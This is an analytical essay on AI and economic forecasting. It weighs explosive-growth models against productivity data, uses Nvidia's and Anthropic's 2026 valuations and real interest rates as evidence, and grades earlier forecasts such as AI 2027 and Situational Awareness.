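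Economists disagree about whether bottlenecks would stop this loop. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which the sectors that are hardest to improve keep growth within bounds. It contrasts this with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power and data as inputs that could become scarce and weaken the loop.

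Another possible bottleneck is checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that people must do to oversee it would prevent runaway growth. That may be right, but output could still rise a hundredfold before reaching that limit if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5 and AI could do unlimited amounts of 99% of them.

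### How often have leading economies sped up?

History gives little support for a sudden acceleration. Jones points out that US GDP per person has grown at a stable rate of roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived (total GDP has grown faster). Laplace's rule, applied to fifteen decades without a lasting acceleration, gives a 1/17 chance, or about 6%, of one in the next decade. The rule doesn't account for anything specific to AI, so 6% is only a starting point.

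The Industrial Revolution is the main exception. Economic historians estimate that output per person grew by around 0.2% a year in England in the centuries before 1700, and by about 1% a year in Britain in the mid-nineteenth century. The growth rate thus rose roughly fivefold over more than a century. Going from 2% to 18% would be a ninefold rise, and most forecasts of explosive growth expect it within a decade or two.

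Countries that are catching up can grow much faster than leading ones. China grew by about 10% a year for three decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed and moving people from farms to factories. This shows that a large country can build housing, roads and power plants fast enough for 10% growth, but no large economy has sustained 30% growth for a decade.

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the economist William Nordhaus, looks for early signs that computers are becoming good enough substitutes for people to make growth explode. If they were, productivity growth should speed up, the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a rising share of all capital. Most of his tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that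 an explosion would have been about a century away. His data came from before ChatGPT, so the same signs are worth checking again.

### What the current figures show

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is growing at a healthy but normal rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. The improvement began about three years before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't explain all of it.

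Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the effect of AI, because the conclusion depends heavily on which quarter and which estimate you use. Newsroom America reported annualised growth of 1.4% for the second quarter of 2026, and the first estimate for the third was 3.6%. The bureau then raised the third-quarter figure to 4.9%, the highest since 2020.

For 2025–2029, the economists in Karger and colleagues' study forecast productivity growth of 2.0% a year overall, 2.5% in the moderate scenario and 3.2% in the rapid one. The latest yearly figure, 2.4%, is closest to the moderate forecast, but one year of data isn't enough to distinguish forecasts that differ by half a percentage point.

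Workers' share of income has fallen faster than the economists expected. They forecast a decline from 55.5% in 2025 to 54.3% in 2030, or to 52% if AI progress was rapid. By the third quarter of 2026 it was already 52.7%, the lowest since the bureau's series began in 1947. The comparison is rough because the survey estimated its levels from an index. The share had also been falling since long before chatbots, but Nordhaus's test of capital's share now looks more positive than when he ran it. His test of productivity growth remains negative.

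AI can raise GDP through spending as well as by making workers more productive. The sums spent on data centres overstate this effect, because GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, GDP rises by $4 billion. A stock market boom can add to this if shareholders feel richer and spend more.

The source of growth matters as much as its speed, because these gains could disappear if companies stopped building or share prices fell, while a firm that has learned to produce more per hour keeps that ability.

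| Reading | Favours modest growth | Favours much faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth over several years | Stays between 1.5% and 2.5% a year | Passes 3.5% and keeps rising |
| Main source of extra GDP | Data-centre building and shareholders' spending | More output per hour in firms that use AI |
| Workers' share of income | Levels off | Keeps falling while productivity speeds up |
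| Tasks that AI can't do | Take up a growing share of spending | Become fewer each year, including in physical work |

The economists gave about a 10% chance that GDP would grow by more than 4% a year in 2025–2029. In the rapid scenario, their forecasts imply a chance of about 34%. If growth did exceed 4%, the probability of rapid progress should therefore rise from 14% to about 48% (0.14 × 0.34 / 0.10). Growth of 3% should change that probability much less, because it is quite likely with or without rapid progress.

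Explosive growth would probably show up in GDP figures well before it peaked. Suppose annual US growth rose from 2.5% in 2026 to 18% in 2035, with the rate increasing by the same proportion each year. Growth would be about 5% in 2029 and over 9% in 2032. Growth of only 3% in 2029 would be strong evidence against that path, but not against a later or more sudden acceleration once robots can do most physical work.

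## What chip-company valuations and interest rates can tell us

Share prices and interest rates reflect what investors expect, so they contain forecasts about AI. They are hard to interpret because each combines several expectations in one number. For example, Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value in the autumn of 2026 while its sales doubled.

### What a share price implies

A share is worth the money its owner can expect from it in future, marked down for the wait and the risk. The price therefore depends on how much profit investors expect, how long they think it will last, and what yearly return they demand. If profits grow at a constant rate for ever, these combine into a short formula:

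price = earnings / (return − growth)

Earnings here are the coming year's profit. If a company will earn $10 billion, its profit grows 4% a year and investors want a 10% return, it is worth 10 / (0.10 − 0.04), or about $167 billion. Anyone who knows the price can rearrange the formula to find the growth that investors are paying for:

growth = return − earnings / price

Nvidia reported a profit of $65.3 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about $261 billion a year. That was 8.6% of its market capitalisation on 20 November, which was $3.03 trillion. Investors who wanted a return of 10% a year, roughly the long-run average for US shares, therefore needed 1.4% a year from growth. At the peak on 6 October, Nvidia was worth $5.86 trillion, according to 金融界's *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (2026). The same profit was 4.5% of that value, so a 10% return would have required growth of 5.5%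 a year.

| Date | Market capitalisation | Growth implied if investors want 8% | 10% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October (peak) | $5.86 trillion | 3.5% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 20 November | $3.03 trillion | −0.6% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 December | About $3.35 trillion | 0.2% | 2.2% | 4.2% |

Even the peak price required far slower growth than AI 2027 predicts. Taken literally, 5.5% growth forever is a little too fast, because a company that always outgrows the economy would eventually become larger than the economy. The formula also stops working if growth reaches the return investors demand, since the price becomes infinite.

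The implied growth rate is a kind of average over all future years, so very different futures can produce the same rate. Suppose Nvidia earned $400 billion in each of the next two years, then its profit dropped to $198 billion and grew 3% a year after that. At a 10% return, the company would also be worth $3.03 trillion. A buyer in November could therefore have paid the same price whether they expected a boom followed by a bust or slow growth for ever.

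The choice of earnings matters just as much. The next table uses the November price and a 10% return.

| Measure of earnings | Amount | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter times four | $261 billion | 1.4% |
| Last four quarters | $226 billion | 2.5% |
| Financial year to January 2026 | $120 billion | 6.0% |
| Money returned to shareholders, latest quarter times four | $112 billion | 6.3% |

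The last row is there because shareholders ultimately want cash. In the latest quarter, Nvidia paid them less than half of its profit, through dividends and share buybacks. It keeps the rest for other uses, including buying stakes in its own customers, and the value of those stakes depends on how the customers do.

Anyone doing this calculation should take profits from company filings and check for one-off items. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia reported a profit of $58.3 billion under standard accounting rules but $45.5 billion on its adjusted measure. Operating profit was almost the same on both, so the difference came from outside the chip business, probably from investment gains. Multiplying the higher figure by four to estimate yearly profit would have included an extra $51 billion that might never recur. The two measures were nearly equal for the October quarter.

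### Nvidia from October to December 2026

Nvidia had forecast sales growth of 70% for its 2028 financial year, while the market had expected 45%. *엔비디아, 3.8%만 더 오르면 시총 6조달러 돌파* (정, 2026) reports that on 5 October option prices implied a 50% chance that the company would be worth $6 trillion by the end of the month, and a 67% chance by 18 December. Yet its shares cost only about 17 times the next year's expected profit, a ratio that Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026) described as near multi-year lows. Many investors evidently expected large profits but doubted that they would last.

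The shares then began to slip as investors questioned how long demand for AI would last. On 8 November Nvidia's board opened an investigation into chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer. US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned on 12 November, according to *Nvidia's comeback bet* (Condon, 2026).

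Five days later Nvidia reported that quarterly revenue had risen 103% in a year, to $115.8 billion. The shares kept falling. They lost 14% on 20 November after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was looking into the company's accounting. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) put the fall from the highest close at more than 47%.

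The board reinstated Huang the following Monday, 23 November, after President Trump pressed it to. The shares rose 31.5% that day, adding more than $950 billion to the company's value.

On 4 December the shares fell another 7.8%. Nvidia announced that its quarterly report to the SEC would be late and that investors could no longer rely on its earlier assurances about its financial controls. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) quotes Nvidia's explanation that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused errors in its past accounts, but until the full report appears, the $65.3 billion profit used in the calculations above is a little less reliable than usual. *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (每日经济新闻, 2026) gave a market capitalisation of $3.30 trillion when the shares were down 9.1% during the day,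 which implies about $3.35 trillion at the close. By then the shares had lost two-thirds of their gain from Huang's return.

### Why the fall is poor evidence about AI demand

Nvidia's share price fell for several reasons at once, and only some of them concerned demand for AI, so the fall is not a clear measure of that demand. Investors were worried about who would run the company, what the investigations would find and whether the accounts were sound. A new US rule also stopped Chinese companies from renting American-designed chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026). Some investors feared that without Huang, Nvidia would stop financing its own customers.

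The valuation formula has the same problem, because we can't tell from the price alone whether investors changed the growth they expected or the return they wanted. The fall from $5.86 trillion to $3.03 trillion could mean that they cut their growth forecast from 5.5% to 1.4%. It could equally mean that they still expected 5.5% growth but wanted a return of 14% instead of 10%, because the company had become riskier to own.

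Suppose a reader had thought there was a 30% chance that demand for AI chips was weakening. A fall this large, after such a scandal, might have been 80% likely if demand was weakening and 60% likely if it wasn't. The reader's estimate should then rise only to 36%.

The jump on 23 November suggests that much of the fall was about Nvidia itself, since Huang's return gave no new information about demand for chips. But the jump doesn't fully separate the causes. Nvidia had invested in the data-centre company CoreWeave and other AI firms, and Gulf Times' *Huang's Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade, but questions remain* (2026) reported that their shares recovered only part of what they had lost since Huang resigned.

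The falls on 4 December are more worrying for AI as a whole. AMD fell 8% and CoreWeave more than 12%, according to The New Statesman's *Nvidia shares fall 8% following delayed financial report filing* (2026). AMD competes with Nvidia and might have gained from its troubles, so something other than Nvidia's delayed filing probably caused the falls. อินโฟเควสท์'s *หุ้น Nvidia ร่วง 7.8% หลังมีข่าวอาจยื่นรายงานผลประกอบการรายไตรมาสล่าช้า* (2026) mentions news the same day that OpenAI's revenue might miss its target, which is relevant to demand.

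Nvidia's sales are better evidence than its share price, but they also need careful interpretation. The company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, 12% more than in the October quarter. But secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the January quarter has an extra week. Per week, the forecast is only about 4% higher, compared with a 20% rise in the October quarter. The forecast may overstate this apparently sharp slowdown, because Nvidia tends to forecast cautiously. Its October-quarter revenue was 6.5% above what analysts had expected.

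Nvidia's orders suggest that it expects growth to continue. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and the new total is more than three years' worth of its present production costs. These commitments are a stronger signal than a forecast because Nvidia would lose money if it were wrong. They also mean that a drop in demand would hurt its profits more than it would have a year ago.

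### Valuing a company without profits

Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the same week that Nvidia's shares fell 23%. Buyers asked for about six times as many shares as Anthropic offered. MarketWatch gave Anthropic's market capitalisation as $1.18 trillion at the end of that week. Part of the difference may come from how each figure counts shares promised to employees and others.

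The formula doesn't work on current earnings here, because Anthropic made an operating loss in its latest quarter. One can instead ask what it would have to earn later. Suppose investors want 10% a year, receive nothing for five years, and expect profits to grow 3% a year after that. A company worth $1.18 trillion today must then be worth $1.9 trillion in five years:

1.18 × 1.10⁵ ≈ 1.90

To justify that value, Anthropic would have to earn 7% of it, or $133 billion, in the sixth year. If it kept 30% of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of about $443 billion, 6.5 times its present rate of $68 billion a year. That is conceivable for a company whose quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, but nearly all of its value depends on profits that don't exist yet. Nvidia, by contrast, could justify its November price by doing little more than maintaining its profits.

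### Testing a $10 trillion forecast against base rates

In early October, Nvidia needed to gain about 14% a year to be worth $10 trillion by the end of 2030. At $3.35 trillion, it now has to triple, which takes about 31% a year. The profit needed to support a $10 trillion valuation depends on how many years' worth of profit investors will pay for.

| Price as a multiple of yearly profit | Profit needed | Yearly growth needed for four years |
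|---|---|---|
| 13 (about the level on 4 December) | $769 billion | 31% |
| 17 (early October, on expected profit) | $588 billion | 22% |
| 25 | $400 billion | 11% |

In the middle row, Nvidia would need $1.04 trillion in yearly sales if it kept its current profit margin of 56%, which is exceptionally high for any company. Those sales would be 2.25 times its present rate of $463 billion and more than any company has ever had. If competition from AMD or from Google's chips cut the margin to 40%, Nvidia would need almost $1.5 trillion.

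*The Base Rate Book* (2016), by Michael Mauboussin and colleagues at the bank Credit Suisse, records how fast US companies of different sizes increased their sales from 1950 to 2015. Companies that started out bigger grew more slowly on average, and fewer of them grew very fast. Amazon, one of the best recent cases of fast growth by a large company, increased its sales by about 20% a year for five years from 2018, starting from $233 billion. From 2021, when its sales were about as large as Nvidia's are now, they grew 11% a year for three years. Nvidia would have to grow at 22% a year, twice as fast as Amazon did from about the same size.

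But Nvidia has beaten such base rates before. Its sales rose from $27 billion in the financial year to January 2023 to $216 billion three years later, growth that would have looked nearly impossible given the history of large companies. If it also meets its forecast of 70% growth for the 2028 financial year, sales will reach about $720 billion. It would then need to grow only 13% a year for three more years to pass $1.04 trillion. The forecast of $10 trillion therefore depends heavily on what happens in the next 14 months.

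A cruder method uses only how much the shares usually move. Suppose Nvidia's shares return 8% a year on average, with a yearly volatility of 45%, which is fairly normal for them. The standard model of share prices then gives the company about a 10% chance of being worth more than $10 trillion at the end of 2030. The same calculation gave about 24% in early October. Neither figure uses knowledge about AI, so someone with good reasons to expect unusual demand for chips can give a higher probability. But anyone who calls the outcome likely should be able to say which of those reasons other investors have missed.

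Cisco, which sold the equipment that directs internet traffic, is the usual cautionary example. In March 2000 it was briefly the world's most valuable company, at about $555 billion, or about 200 times its yearly profit. For investors to earn 10% a year at that price, profit would have had to grow 9.5% a year forever. Over the following decade the internet spread as its supporters had hoped, and Cisco's sales doubled and its profit nearly tripled. Its shares still lost more than 85% of their value by 2002 and did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025.

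At its peak, Nvidia was valued at about 22 times its annualised profit, a far lower multiple than Cisco's. Cisco's shareholders paid too much for profits that did arrive, and Nvidia's are less exposed to that problem. They have more to fear from today's profits disappearing, if customers cut their orders or rivals force prices down. In the 1990s, some telecoms firms bought equipment with money lent by its manufacturers, as Marketplace's *Should Nvidia's $5 trillion valuation set off alarm bells?* (2025) describes, and the orders stopped when those firms failed.

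A steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely, but it does not make a loss certain. The best evidence for whole industries is *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by the economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You. They found 40 cases since the 1920s in which a US industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. When shares rose by 150%, such a crash followed about 80% of the time. But average returns after a run-up were not unusually low, because shares in the industries that escaped a crash often kept rising.

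Nvidia's shares rose by roughly 90% in the two years before the October peak, and the whole market rose too, so Nvidia's rise alone would not have met the study's test. Before using the 21-in-40 figure, a reader would need to check whether the chip industry as a whole met the test.

### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Share prices are an ambiguous guide to whether investors expect explosive economic growth. Faster growth would raise profits, but it would probably also raise the return investors demand, which lowers prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation) are a clearer guide.

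People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Chow and colleagues therefore expect real interest rates to rise if people believe advanced AI is near, whether they think it will go very well or very badly. They find that real rates tend to be higher in countries where forecasters expect faster long-run growth.

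The standard formula in economics is

real rate ≈ impatience + θ × growth

where impatience is how much people prefer money now even if they won't be richer later, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, θ of 1 and growth of 2% a year, the real rate is about 3%. If everyone expected 18% growth, it would be about 19%.

More realistically, suppose investors see a 20% chance of 18% annual growth over the next ten years and an 80% chance of 2%. The ten-year real interest rate would then be about 4.75%. That is lower than the roughly 6% implied by averaging the two growth rates, because a bond also insures against the boom never arriving. The price of a government bond that pays an inflation-adjusted $100 in ten years would fall from about $74 to $63. Investors who saw the boom coming before everyone else could make money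 by betting against such bonds.

Bond markets do not seem to expect rapid economic change from AI. At the end of 2025, ten-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded about 2% a year, much as they did before the 2008 financial crisis. Rates have since risen, but probably not by enough to suggest that investors now expect such change. In the summer of 2026, investors accepted 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt for Anthropic's chips, a real return of about 3.2% if inflation is 2.5%, as expected. The US government borrows at lower rates than companies do, so the real return on its debt should be lower.

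By early December, traders saw a nearly 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). This is weak evidence for the theory, because the Federal Reserve sets a very short-term rate and raises it mainly to control inflation. The yield on long-term inflation-linked bonds is a better indicator.

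Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the idea more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by measuring US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect an earlier boom, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. This could mean that investors lowered their growth forecasts, or that they came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. The sample includes only a few releases, and other news affected bonds in the same weeks.

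Relying on interest rates has several problems. James Hamilton and colleagues found in 2016 that the link between rates and growth was weak in long historical data. Real rates can also rise because governments borrow more, or because companies borrow to build data centres that later fail. The formula also assumes that bond buyers will share in the growth. If AI enriched a few owners and threatened everyone else's wages, most people might save more, which would push rates down even as the economy boomed.

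Bond investors may also be wrong. Betting on a boom ten years away ties up money for years, and a fund manager can lose clients before the bet pays off. The payoff is worth less to investors if everyone is already rich by then, and worthless if everyone is dead. So prices may adjust slowly even if some investors are convinced a boom is coming.

Low real rates are therefore decent evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth within about ten years, and weaker evidence that it won't happen. They are little help in judging milder forecasts, because AI could do a large share of bookkeeping, or triple Nvidia's profits, without adding much to overall economic growth. Interpreting a sudden rise in real rates would require the same caution. In early 2000, when many investors believed the internet had permanently raised growth, ten-year inflation-linked bonds yielded more than 4%, but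 the US economy was in recession a year later.

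## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Several well-known AI forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened. Most of the people who graded these forecasts also wrote them, and the grades often depend on how they counted.

### AI 2027's first year

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, the team estimated how fast events had moved as a percentage of the predicted pace. The overall result was about 65%.

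| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The SWE-bench forecast was one of the worst. The best score rose from 72% to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted 13-point gain. Compute was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run. For METR's time horizons (at 80% success), the result depends on which forecast curve is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on the team's original, mistaken graph, but at 104% of the pace of a central path from the team's model.

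The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts that this looks worse than it is, because they had also lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story. If they had predicted a rise from 1.2 to 1.4, and the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25, the rise would be as large as they predicted, but only a quarter of it would appear to have happened when measured from their original starting point.

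The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight, which yields 58–66% depending on the method of averaging. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of them are about compute. If those seven averaged 100%, for example, the other eight would have to average about 53% to produce the 75% mean. Counting compute as one of five equal categories, with the rest still averaging 53%, would lower the mean to 62%.

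The team gave compute less weight because it was less sure what models will do with a given amount of compute than how much compute there will be. That weighting makes sense for judging when AI will automate research, and it lowered the team's own score. For forecasting chip sales, the compute predictions alone are a better guide.

The team judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, including its prediction that computer-using agents would struggle to find many users in 2025. The team admits that some of these were easy because they were already true when the story came out. The story clearly overestimated the gap between companies. It puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the team now estimates that the real leader is at most two months ahead of other US companies.

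### How the end of 2026 compares

In AI 2027, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. (Lifland later said on Second Thoughts that the story seems to show $3 trillion for December.) Anthropic's present rate of $68 billion a year is about 24% above the story's end-of-2026 figure, and its revenue had been ahead of the story for months. A forum commenter, baybar 1, pointed out that Anthropic had already reached $44 billion a year, which the story's company reaches between September 2026 and January 2027.

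At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth either 51% or 70% of the $2.5 trillion that AI 2027 predicted, depending on which shares are counted. Counting only shares outstanding, it was worth $1.28 trillion, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports a value of more than $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50, which seems to be based on the wider share count that gave $1.5 trillion at $83 a share. On that wider count, the closing price of $97.17 implies about $1.76 trillion. Anthropic was worth 19 to 26 times its yearly revenue, compared with 45 times for the company in AI 2027. The story therefore underestimated sales and overestimated how much investors would pay for them.

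### Later gradings of AI 2027

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, estimated that events in autumn 2025 were about one month behind the AI 2027 scenario. Events that the scenario dates to August had happened by the end of September. Counting from the scenario's publication in April, five months of its events took six months, a pace of about 83%.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the team's own estimate to 70–90% in August. The new figure isn't fully comparable with the earlier 65% because the team had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. Their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. Another prediction for mid-2026, that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects, also seems to have failed.

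In the most recent comparison, AI progress is ahead of the story. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level the story reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The team had overestimated progress in 2025, then underestimated it in 2026. All its members now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

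This evidence is weaker than a revenue figure. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that extra compute for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. He adds that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master other work, where the data that models need may be harder to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

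### Situational Awareness

At least three people have published scorecards of Aschenbrenner's essay. Nathan Delisle checked its growth rates after a year and found them roughly right, though individual models were above or below the trend by up to a factor of about three.

The other two scorecards, both from 2026, relied heavily on AI. For the March scorecard, Anthropic's model Claude gathered the evidence and wrote the analysis, Google's Gemini criticised it, and a person supplied the prompts and adjusted the presentation. For the mid-2026 scorecard, Claude helped substantially with the research and drafting, and the author reviewed the sources and took responsibility for the grades.

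The mid-2026 scorecard covers eight predictions and marks three as on track: models would outperform college graduates at knowledge work, effective compute would keep growing at the assumed rate, and investment would rise towards trillions of dollars. Two predictions, AGI by 2027 and a US government AI project, are still open, and two others are too early to grade. The only one marked wrong is that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade. The best Chinese open-source models were three to six months behind the leading private models.

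Aschenbrenner's forecast for the largest cluster in 2026 also did well. He expected it to have the equivalent of a million H100s and use a gigawatt of power. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s and nearly a gigawatt of power. But he was describing a cluster that trains a single model, and OpenAI used 100,000 or so chips for GPT-6, equivalent to perhaps 250,000 H100s, a quarter of the number he forecast.

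Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was his forecast that a company would reach revenue of $100 billion a year around mid-2026. None did, and Anthropic was still well short of it in the third quarter. FutureSearch expects Anthropic to reach $128 billion by May 2027, with an 80% interval of $92–188 billion. If that is right, Anthropic will pass $100 billion in early 2027, more than half a year later than Aschenbrenner expected.

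### Two older scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI progress. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date could have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Some events came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. He predicted that AI would match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human opponents in an online league in 2022. He has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

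Kokotajlo and his co-authors cite this success as a reason to take AI 2027 seriously. It is a reason, but people remember the 2021 scenario because it turned out well. If 100 people write scenarios and each has a 5% chance of looking that good by luck, about five will on average. AI 2027 is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's skill because thousands of people read it before anyone knew the results.

*The next decades might be wild*, a story Marius Hobbhahn published in December 2022, imagines what the world would look like if AI that transforms the economy were likely to arrive around 2036. In the story, the 2020s are a decade of prototypes. By about 2030, people use AI assistants as routinely as they used Google in 2022, and AI tools more than double a programmer's output and can make a realistic 30-minute video from a written description.

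Within four months, in early April 2023, he added a note that these dates were too late and that many of the events he had placed in the 2030s would happen before 2030. In his new median forecast, an AI would in effect run a company the size of Google. Chatbots spread much faster than he had first expected, but his original date for video still looks reasonable. In August 2026, even a coherent four-minute film was slightly beyond what AI could make from a short prompt. He may have revised too many of his dates because of one surprise.

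### Surveys and longer track records

Surveys with many forecasters or many questions are more informative than single scenarios, which are small samples. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
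| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

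The respondents forecast benchmark scores well, overestimating only SWE-bench. They underestimated revenue by almost half, although they were unusually optimistic about AI progress and half of them expected AI to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Part of the reason was that the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure instead of the true one, which was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given about $19 billion.

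People who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate forecasts for 2025. Accurately predicting next year's benchmark scores is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster is right about when AI will surpass human workers.

Expert forecasters with less interest in AI have made worse mistakes. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Their Brier scores were very poor, at 0.95 and 0.84 respectively. The AI Digest respondents had an easier task, since they were forecasting only one year ahead.

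The longest public track record belongs to the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next year. It has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The predictions don't include probabilities, and many are about unusual events, so a 48% hit rate could reflect real skill. Many of the missed predictions were too early. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

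In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, listed five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, AI should do about four of the first group and one of the second. She reviewed the list in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It had also done enough new mathematics to meet the intent of one of the harder predictions, though it may not have been able to write the paper well enough by itself. She found no sign that AI could organise a wedding, and was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

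### Which kinds of claim do best?

These results suggest some patterns, though a few rest on very little evidence.

| Kind of claim | Usual error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and spending | Small | AI 2027's compute was mostly on pace, and investment outran Aschenbrenner's forecast |
| Revenue | Too low | AI Digest respondents and AI 2027, but Aschenbrenner was too high |
| Benchmarks | Small over one year, much too low over three | AI Digest respondents, superforecasters in 2022 |
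| Adoption and public reaction | Mixed | Chatbots spread faster than Hobbhahn expected, while propaganda and public concern lagged |
| Jobs | Too early | Hinton on radiologists, the first wave of layoffs in the Citrini scenario |
| Company values and deals | Too early or wrong | AI 2027 on company value, the State of AI Report on mergers |

Compute is probably the easiest to forecast because companies order chips and start building data centres long before they use them. There is no similar early sign for revenue, but extending simple trends has worked fairly well. Epoch AI projected forward revenue growth of 3.4-fold a year at OpenAI and tenfold at Anthropic, and estimated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic was already well ahead in the second quarter of 2026, earlier than the central estimate but within the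 interval.

Company valuations and deals are harder to predict because they depend on a few people's decisions and on investors' moods. The State of AI Report was right on seven of ten predictions about products and company behaviour, but only one of four about investment. That difference could be luck, since a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 17% of the time if both kinds were equally easy to predict.

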